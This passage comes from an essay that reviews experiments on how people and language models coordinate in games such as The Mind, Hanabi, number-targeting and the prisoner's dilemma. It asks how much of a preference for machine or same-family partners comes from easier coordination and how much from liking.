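In the study, 150 people each played one game of ten levels (110 cards) with one of five programmed partners, 30 people per partner.

- **Linear, fixed tempo.** This program waits half a second for every step between the last card played and its own lowest card. After a 12, it waits 15 seconds before playing a 42.
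- **Bayesian, fixed tempo.** This program treats the person's silence as evidence that they hold no low card. It plays as soon as it is 85 per cent confident that its own card is the lowest.
- **Linear and Bayesian with calibration.** These two programs also adjust their tempo after each card. If the person takes one second per step, the program's estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.65 seconds.
- **Random.** Every second, this program plays its lowest card with probability one half.

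Yang and colleagues also paired these partners with ten language models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which received the game as text. These three models also played as computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and click buttons on the same web page that people used. Each model played ten games with each partner.

The best models did as well as people or better. Some text-prompted models played more cards correctly than the most efficient human players and finished sooner, although their time was simulated and so isn't strictly comparable. The computer-use agents matched human success rates but took much longer.

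People were the only group whose success rate at The Mind rose over the game with all five kinds of partner. Most models became either more accurate and slower, or faster and less accurate. The human trend was modest, and over the whole game it was clearly significant only with the linear partner that kept a fixed tempo. Success also rose with the random partner, whose timing has no pattern to learn, so part of the improvement probably came from practice at the game itself. Each person kept the same partner throughout, so the experiment can't separate getting better at the game from getting to know a partner.

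Yang and colleagues' comparison of errors gives a better idea of the size of the gain. The table shows how often players with calibrating partners played too early in the first and last third of their 55 cards in each game.

| Player | Partner | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

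People cut their errors by about a third with the linear partner and a quarter with the Bayesian one, but they still made more errors at the end than GPT-6. The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 points, so the people did most of the adapting.

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted little. Their results clearly support this for the linear partner. With the Bayesian partner, GPT-6's errors started lower than people's but fell by a similar proportion, 28 per cent. With only ten games per partner, it is hard to tell whether that fall was real.

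Other evidence suggests that people adjusted to their partner. Yang and colleagues tested which of several simple strategies best explained the player's timing in each game. With the random partner and the fixed linear one, people mostly behaved as if they waited about the same time whatever their cards. With the other three, they behaved more like Bayesian players. For most models, the same strategy fitted best whoever the partner was.

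Few people could explain what they were doing. When asked afterwards to describe their strategy, 33 of the 150 mentioned the partner's timing, 10 mentioned counting seconds, and 36 wrote "NA". One person tried to slow the partner down by pausing between cards, which would work on a calibrating partner but not on one with a fixed tempo.

The text-prompted models' timing would be awkward to learn because it changed with how often Yang and colleagues asked them whether to wait or play (every second, half second or quarter second). The models apparently responded partly to how many times they had already waited, rather than to how long. Larger models did this less. A person used to such a model's tempo might have to relearn it if a developer changed how often the software queried the model.

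### Adding up to a hidden number

People playing The Mind learned about a program built to follow one consistent strategy. In a group, each player has to adapt to several others who are also adapting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models at a game where the players' numbers have to add up to a hidden target.

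Suppose the target is 50 and three players submit 10, 20 and 15. Their total is 45, so everyone is told either "too low" or "too low by 5", depending on the version. Nobody sees anyone else's number. The players then submit new numbers until their total matches the target or they have played 15 rounds. The human data came from an experiment published in 2011, in which 18 groups of 2 to 17 people each played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback. Maini and colleagues ran groups of the same sizes with DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind today's leading models.

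Human groups got faster as they played more games. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", they needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game, or between three and four fewer by the fifth game of that kind. With exact feedback, the drop was 0.57 rounds per game. About three-quarters of the groups improved. The models' speed mostly stayed flat, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse with exact feedback when it reasoned step by step.

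The models didn't always do worse. The table shows the average number of rounds needed, with unsolved games counted as 15. The model figure in each case is the best result from seven combinations of model and prompt, so it overstates how well the models typically did.

| Group size | People, exact feedback | Best model, exact feedback | People, direction only | Best model, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
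| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |

Again some models were as good as people or better on average, but people had more to show for their experience.

Human groups settled into roles, with some people keeping the same number for an entire game and leaving the adjusting to others. With exact feedback, 4 per cent of players did this in small groups, 12 per cent in medium groups and 19 per cent in large ones. This makes the game easier, since fewer people are changing the total at once. No model kept its number for a whole game, and many changed it in nearly every round, even when the group was close to the target.

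The models also overcorrected. If the total was 20 too low, a human group would typically raise it by about 15 and a model group by about 28, so the models tended to swing from one side of the target to the other.

Similarity makes it harder for copies to reach a target total. If three copies always submit the same number, their total is always a multiple of three, so they can never reach 50. Maini and colleagues observed identical guesses in groups made up of one model, but mixing different models didn't help, and neither did a prompt that encouraged the agents to take consistent roles.

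Maini and colleagues changed this habit by using reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. The model's probability of keeping its number rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent. Groups with intermediate versions of the model often solved the most games in the fewest rounds, which makes sense because a group can't correct an error if no member changes its number.

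People in this study played only with other people, so it measured how they learn about human partners. With exact feedback, though, a person paired with one model could work out how it behaves by keeping their own number fixed, because any change in the error would then come from the model. In a group of 17, the person would see only the combined effect of 16 partners.

### What people expect from a hint

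People also bring their own habits, some of which may be wrong for a machine partner. Researchers can measure this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each played card was to fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtracted how often the cards actually failed.

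For example, suppose a player knows only that a card is red or blue and not a 1, and the cards in view leave a 5 in 8 chance that it can't yet be played. If players lose a life on only 1 in 8 such plays, the gap is 50 percentage points. They must be getting information from somewhere else, most likely their partner's choice of hint.

The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people on a site where keen Hanabi players meet. It was 16.4 points in an earlier experiment, in which 228 people played with one of three programs. Two of the programs chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do with them. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning.

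People took about the same risk with all three programs. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the cards they played had a 38 to 41 per cent chance of failing. But with Outer, 34.4 per cent actually failed, compared with 14.4 per cent for the program where people did best. People seem to have kept reading intentions into Outer's hints that weren't there. They had little chance to learn otherwise, since the median participant played only two games and the program could change between games.

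### Conventions that people and agents share

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) used the same measure to find individual conventions. They compared the human pairs with agents trained by off-belief learning, which makes an agent read hints literally. The training has five levels. Level 1 uses no conventions, and each later level can read more into a hint than the one before. The table compares level 5 with people.

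| When the player plays a card | Share of agents' plays | Agents' gap | Share of people's plays | People's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about it | 40.4% | 40 points | 29.0% | 41 points |
| Right after a number hint about it | 24.3% | 12 points | 24.5% | 20 points |
| Right after a colour hint about another card | 0.3% | 14 points | 2.6% | 61 points |

The first row shows a convention that both groups use, which is that a colour hint means "play this card". The agents' gap is only 1 point at level 1, so they pick up the convention over the later levels of training. A person from this community and a level 5 agent would have little to learn about each other's colour hints. With a level 1 agent, the person would have to learn that a colour hint doesn't mean "play this card".

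The last row shows the main difference, a move called a finesse that experienced players use. By hinting at one card, a player signals that the partner should play another. In one version, the card played had received no hint. It should have failed 69.6 per cent of the time but failed only 5.7 per cent. The players' community publishes and teaches this convention. None of the agent levels learned it, and programs trained to imitate human games lost it too.

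A person who used a finesse with a level 5 agent might cause an error, because the agent would probably take the hint as an instruction to play the hinted card. Once the person has noticed this, they can simply stop using the move, which accounts for only a small share of plays. Adapting in the other direction seems harder, at least for agents trained this way.

In Hanabi, unlike in the number question, an agent has many conventions, which can partly replace one another. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from playing a card right after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later instead, and their score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. They also blocked the eight conventions that contributed most to the gap. Blocking these one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, while blocking them all together lowered it by 1.84. If the same holds for a person who is still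 learning an agent's conventions, missing one would lower the score only a little, but missing several would lower it by more than the sum of the individual losses.

The agents in this comparison aren't language models. The study also compares recorded games, so it can't show how long a person would take to learn an agent's conventions.

### Learning from a live language model

No published experiment appears to measure how many rounds a person needs to learn what a live language model will choose. The closest evidence is the tangram study by Jones and colleagues, in which pairs of a person and GPT-5 gained about 16 points in accuracy over 50 rounds. That was slightly more than human pairs gained, but the mixed pairs started much lower. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the person learning GPT-5's way of describing figures, because GPT-5 was also responding to the person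 and each figure came up only five times.

Other long games with live models measure cooperation rather than learning. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played three 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against language-model agents, which the researchers presented as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. *Playing Against the Machine* also used the prisoner's dilemma. A player may predict the partner perfectly and still defect, so changes in cooperation don't measure how well people have learned the partner's habits.

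A direct test would be easy to run with the naming questions. People would answer the same twelve questions several times with one model, seeing its answer after each attempt, and researchers would count the rounds until people matched the model as often as its copy does. According to the calculation, one round per question should be enough if people repeat the answer they have just seen and the model doesn't change its answer in response. It is unknown whether people would do that, since someone who has just seen the model answer 1 might still expect a different answer next time.

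## How much of a preference for machine partners is easier coordination

A person who knows which answers a model tends to give has a reason to choose it as a partner, whether or not they like machines. A language model that prefers its own copies could have the same reason, since copies match each other easily. The choice alone doesn't show whether the model prefers copies for their own sake or because they improve its chance of winning the prize.

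### Prize, match rate and liking

A simple formula separates the two motives:

value of a partner = prize × chance of matching + liking for that kind of partner.

Liking here means the amount the chooser would give up to have that kind of partner, regardless of how the game turns out. It is negative if the chooser would give up something to avoid that kind of partner.

With a prize of 1 and the match rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured, the expected prize is 0.72 with a copy and 0.53 with a different model, so a model whose only goal is the prize should pick the copy. With a person, the expected prize would be about 0.30, based on the earlier estimate for mixed pairs.

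A model could pick the copy even if it disliked copies. If its liking were −0.1 for copies and 0 for other models, it would value a copy at 0.62 and another model at 0.53.

An experimenter could measure liking by offering a bonus for choosing the different model and raising it until the chooser switches. Someone who cares only about payoff switches once the bonus passes 0.19. If a chooser instead switches at 0.25, liking accounts for the other 0.06, and easier coordination explains 0.19 ÷ 0.25, or 76 per cent, of the preference. Raising the prize to 10 would be a further check, because the payoff-only switching point would rise to 1.9 while the part due to liking should stay about the same.

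The chooser acts on the match rate it expects, which may differ from the actual rate. A model that wrongly believes its copies always agree expects to gain more than 0.19 by choosing them.

### Three tests

Three simpler comparisons also help to separate the two terms.

One test changes only the partner's label. The partner behaves the same way under either label, so if the chooser treats it differently, the chooser either likes one kind of partner more or expects the two kinds to behave differently.

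Another approach uses games where players don't need to match each other's choices, such as dividing money. Easier coordination gives no advantage in these games, so a player who gives more to a machine than to a person in the same position shows a liking for machines.

The last test uses games that reward difference, where the first term becomes prize × (1 − chance of matching). At the rates from the naming questions, a copy is worth 0.73 as a partner and a different model 0.91. A model that maximizes its payoff should therefore avoid copies, unlike one that is loyal to its own kind.

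Letting the same model choose its partner in both a matching game and a differing game puts bounds on how much it likes one partner more than the other. The table shows which partner it would choose if the prize were 1.

| Extra liking for copies over other models | Matching game | Differing game |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.18 | Copy | Copy |
| Between −0.19 and 0.18 | Copy | Different model |
| Below −0.19 | Different model | Different model |

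These limits come from averages and vary between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 per cent of the time when they were supposed to differ, so a copy is worth only 0.07 in that game. If a different model is worth the average 0.91, Gemma would choose a copy only if its extra liking for copies were above 0.84. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose copies agreed 12 per cent of the time, the extra liking would only have to be above 0.03.

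No published experiment appears to have let models choose their partners in a differing game, so the evidence comes from the other two tests and from studies of partner choice in other tasks.

### Changing only the label

Labels barely changed how often copies matched in the naming questions, but they have larger effects in games about generosity.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and the players split it equally, so for each point a model put in, it lost 0.2 points and its partner gained 0.8. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. The second description was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3.

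The table shows how many more points per round each model gave, on average, when the prompt used its own name for the partner.

| Model | Both told to put the common good first | Both told to put their own payoff first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

All four models gave less to a supposed copy of themselves under one instruction and more under the other, whereas a steady preference for their own kind would have raised contributions under both. When Long and Teplica rewrote the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and stopped asking for their reasoning, the changes under both instructions shrank to less than 0.7 points. When four real copies played together, Claude Sonnet 4 under the common-good instruction gave up to 2.5 points more if the prompt named the others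 as copies, the reverse of its earlier response.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, 70 per cent of the time, and cooperated less as the score rose further.

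Some of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and mostly assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Suppose two players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. If the score is *s*, cooperating is worth 30*s* on average. Defecting is worth 17, because the partner then defects whether or not it makes the same choice. Cooperation therefore pays when *s* is above 17/30, or about 57 per cent. Similarity matters here because it makes a matching choice more likely, as in the first term of the formula, and the model doesn't need to like its partner.

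The models' written reasoning fits this account. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the justifications, which emphasized the player's own payoff at every score and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. They cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the two are the same model. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

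*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds something closer to liking, or at least to trust, in how often models go along with a majority. Models followed an unlabelled majority 13.3 per cent of the time, and 17.4 per cent when the prompt contrasted AIs with humans and presented the majority as fellow AIs. A majority from the model's own family had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Even the four-point effect may reflect a belief that AIs are more often right.

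People react to the label too, but in the other direction. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over 12 points, where at least two had to agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all were people. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round and those labelled Human earned £0.88.

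Players labelled AI got worse terms in the deals they joined, which accounts for 71 per cent of that gap. The rest arose because fewer deals included them. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent with each label and made a two-player deal, the deal was with the "Human" 62.9 per cent of the time. The gap barely changed over ten rounds with the same partners, even though people had time to see how the supposed AI bargained. The players were all in the United States, and the experiment can't separate dislike of machines from expectations about how they bargain. If the bias carries over to matching games, people who choose machine partners there do so despite the AI label.

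### Dividing money

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Six models proposed how to split sums from $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a person, and the prompt described the responder as an AI or a person.

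The table shows the offers, as percentages of the sum, that Araujo and Uhlig's regression implies when the model played for itself. The regression fits straight lines, which go above 100 for Llama 3.3 in two cells. The table shows those cells as 100.

| Model | $10, to an AI | $10, to a person | $10,000, to an AI | $10,000, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 54 | 50 | 6 | 50 |
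| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 11 | 5 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 17 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 81 | 32 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 78 | 48 | 57 |

Four of the six models offered a person more than an AI at $10, and five did at $10,000. DeepSeek and Gemma favoured the AI at $10 and the person at $10,000, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite, so these exceptions don't look like a stable preference for machines.

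The ultimatum game doesn't completely remove the first term of the formula, because a proposer earns something only if the responder accepts. People often reject low offers. When the models played as responders, the smallest share they would accept ranged from 0.2 per cent on average for GPT-5 mini to 47 per cent for Mistral. A self-interested proposer should offer a person more if it expects people to be harder to satisfy. Many of the models' explanations gave rejection as the main danger, although Araujo and Uhlig caution that a stated reason doesn't prove how a model arrived at its offer. Rejection risk can explain why DeepSeek offered an AI only 6 per cent of $10,000, but hardly why Llama 3.2 offered a person 84 per cent.

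Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbots made more moderate offers, averaging between 30 and 47 per cent, and all five offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was a person.

In the dictator game, the other player has to take what the proposer gives, so there is no risk of rejection. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten models in this game and the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game. The generosity of the other five can't be a response to rejection risk, so a larger offer to a person from models like these is better evidence of a preference for people, or of a learned norm about how to treat them.

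In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents divided points between two others. They favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group described as human. So when models didn't have to match a partner's choice, they showed little sign of preferring machines to people, and the larger offers mostly went to people.

### Choosing a partner

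Studies of delegation come closest to a real choice of partner. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from seven developers long tasks and let each model hand parts of the work to any of the others. They compared how often models chose one from their own developer with the rate expected by chance. If a developer had three of the 11 models, for example, each would choose one of the other two by chance 2 times in 10.

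GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models chose each other about as often as chance would predict, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models only 0.70 times as often. A general preference for models from the same developer would have raised all three rates.

The naming rates don't carry over to delegation, because delegation isn't a matching game. The helper sees only the instructions for its part of the work, and its value depends on how well it understands them and how good it is at the task. A sibling might understand the instructions better, which would make coordination easier, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure that. The models also didn't choose well on ability. When they saw only the possible helpers' names, they chose the one with the best record on the relevant skill 14 per cent of the time. That rose to 30 per cent when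 they could look up each helper's record, though the quality of the finished work stayed about the same.

A pilot test in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) shows that a model's preference for strong models can look like a preference for its own family. GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B could each pass hard exam questions to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or one of two Qwen models, and were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose a GPT model 98 per cent of the time. But Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 73 per cent of the time, although two of its four options were Qwen models.

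In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six partners for a task in each of 375 trials in July 2026. They described the partners as identical in ability, speed and cost, differing only in personality. Five descriptions each stressed one trait, such as openness or conscientiousness, and the sixth was balanced.

When the chooser had no assigned personality, it chose partners according to the task. It picked the open partner in every trial that called for new ideas and the conscientious one in 97 per cent of the planning trials. When Wang, Chiu and colleagues gave the chooser a personality too, one candidate always had the same description as the chooser. The chooser picked that candidate less than one time in six, the rate expected by chance. It apparently treated personality as a sign of who would do the job well, and had no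 preference for a similar partner.

All the candidates ran on the same model, so the experiment couldn't test whether models prefer copies of themselves to other models or people. No study appears to measure both partner choice and match rate in the same models. Ballestero and colleagues assigned the partners in their experiment, and GPT-5.5, the model with the strongest preference for its own developer, wasn't among the 16 they tested.

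### When partners can talk

All the match rates used so far come from players who couldn't communicate. If two players can talk before naming a city, one can propose Paris and the other can agree. The chance of matching then approaches 1 with any partner, so the copy's advantage of 0.19 nearly disappears.

A machine can still be the better partner in a game where players may break their word. In *Playing Against the Machine*, participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. The payoffs were the same as in the worked example above, with 37 points for a player who defected while the other cooperated. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

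| Partner and chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round of each game | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69.0% |

A single conversation produced nearly all of the effect. With chat before every round, joint cooperation was 14 points higher with the AI than between two people.

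People's own choices explain only part of that gap. They cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2, about 8 points more than with another person, and in the last three games this difference was no longer statistically significant. The rest came from their partners' choices. When a person cooperated, GPT-5.2 also cooperated in about 98 per cent of rounds (83.2 ÷ 85), compared with about 90 per cent for a human partner (69 ÷ 77). The model cooperated in the first round of nearly every game and rarely defected first.

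A person who preferred GPT-5.2 in this game could therefore have chosen it because it keeps agreements, rather than because they shared a focal point with it or liked machines. An estimated 40 per cent of people cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15 per cent who did so with a person.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Pairs with the AI had 120 seconds to chat, to allow for its slower replies, while pairs of people had 40, and the two groups played at different universities. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether the AI was also the better partner without it.

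### The share that coordination explains

The table shows how much value the machine partner gains from easier matching when the prize is 1, and what share of a preference for that partner this gain could explain. In the fifth row, the person also knows other people's most common answers, and would match another person 49 per cent of the time by giving those answers.

| Choice | Value added by matching | Share of a preference explained |
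|---|---|---|
| A model chooses a copy over another model, matching game | +0.19 | Up to all of it |
| A model chooses a copy over a person, matching game | about +0.42 | Up to all of it |
| A model chooses a copy over another model, differing game | −0.18 | None |
| A person chooses a model over a person, first meeting | about −0.01 | None |
| A person who knows the model's favourites chooses it over a person | +0.23 to +0.36 | Up to all of it |
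| A model gives work to a sibling model | Unknown | Unknown |
| A person chooses an AI over a person, with chat | Unknown | Unknown |

Easier coordination could explain up to all of a preference for machine partners. The evidence doesn't allow a more precise estimate, because nobody has measured how strongly models or people prefer machine partners in a matching game. If a model would give up 0.19 of the prize to play with a copy, easier coordination would explain the whole preference, and if it would give up 0.38, coordination would explain half. In delegation, the benefit from easier coordination is also unknown, because nobody has measured whether a model's instructions work better with a sibling than with an equally able model from another developer.
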